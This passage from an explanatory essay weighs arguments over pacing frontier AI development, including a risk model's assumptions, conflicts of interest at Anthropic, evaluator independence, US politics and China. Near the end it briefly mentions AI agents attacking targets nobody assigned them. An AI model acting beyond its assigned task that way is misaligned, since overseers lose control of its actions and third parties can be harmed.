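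The result also depends heavily on the 75% figure. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher estimates 5 to 10%. By his formula, a 10% risk at full speed would make the two promises certain to conflict only if safety research were less than about 21% as productive as he assumes. His model also leaves out whether companies would obey, how a rival would react, and whether anyone could measure a monthly chance of catastrophe accurately enough to enforce the limit.

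### Whom to trust with the decision

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting Amodei set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he grants that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. A law that required the tests Anthropic already carries out would impose new costs mainly on its competitors.

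The charge needs some qualification, since a limit on the newest models restricts the leading company most. But the limit also protects the leader from a competitor's sudden breakthrough. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) similarly argues that the wish to slow down may be sincere and still strategically useful to the leading companies, which could use the time to deal with imbalances created by their own rapid progress. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when it announced its training delay, so shareholders did not lose money that day, though the rise may have had many causes.

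Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them with supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because governments require them to. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much would soon apply to work there, and that if the company's backers matched its salaries, the evaluators would not be independent. He fears a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

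Amodei partly answers this in Part 2, where he asks for mandatory tests and for government power to block a model. He also writes that nobody should rely only on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could put the public at risk. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey every rule. This still leaves the question of who pays the evaluators. The government could hire them with money from a tax on AI companies.

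Governments have interests of their own. According to a policy scholar Stanton interviewed, voters showed in the election that they were unhappy about AI, and Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have promised AI legislation. The scholar thinks Republicans have had little room to act because Trump supports the leaders of AI companies. Another scholar expects Trump to veto the Democrats' legislation.

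If China ignored a limit on AI development, the limit could last only as long as the American lead. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in an emergency, but it would not commit either country to slowing down.

Some people distrust Anthropic for going too fast. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company sets an example that others copy, because it also encourages companies to race towards superintelligence. He accepts that it is worrying for pacing to give some group power over everybody's future, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

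### Facts, values and trust

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can observe whether AI is taking over more of the work of building its successors, and whether newer agents still attack targets that nobody assigned to them. They can also test whether a safety method developed on one model still works on a stronger one, which would help show how productive safety research is. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over such facts. Both would accept a delay to reduce the danger, but Amodei thinks a year or two could achieve a lot, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. They also disagree about whether an early pause would make an agreement with China more likely, and that can't be settled without trying it.

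Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the exact risk. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure can reasonably accept more danger than a healthy parent of young children, and a person who takes future generations into account should accept less than either. People also disagree about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

Disagreements about trust concern who should judge the evidence and act on it. A person could accept all of Amodei's warnings and still refuse to let AI companies choose the inspectors. Another could want strict limits in principle but expect the current government to use them against its opponents, or China to cheat. Better safety research won't remove these doubts, but evaluators whom companies can't hire or fire would resolve some of them, as would inspections that rival governments can check themselves.
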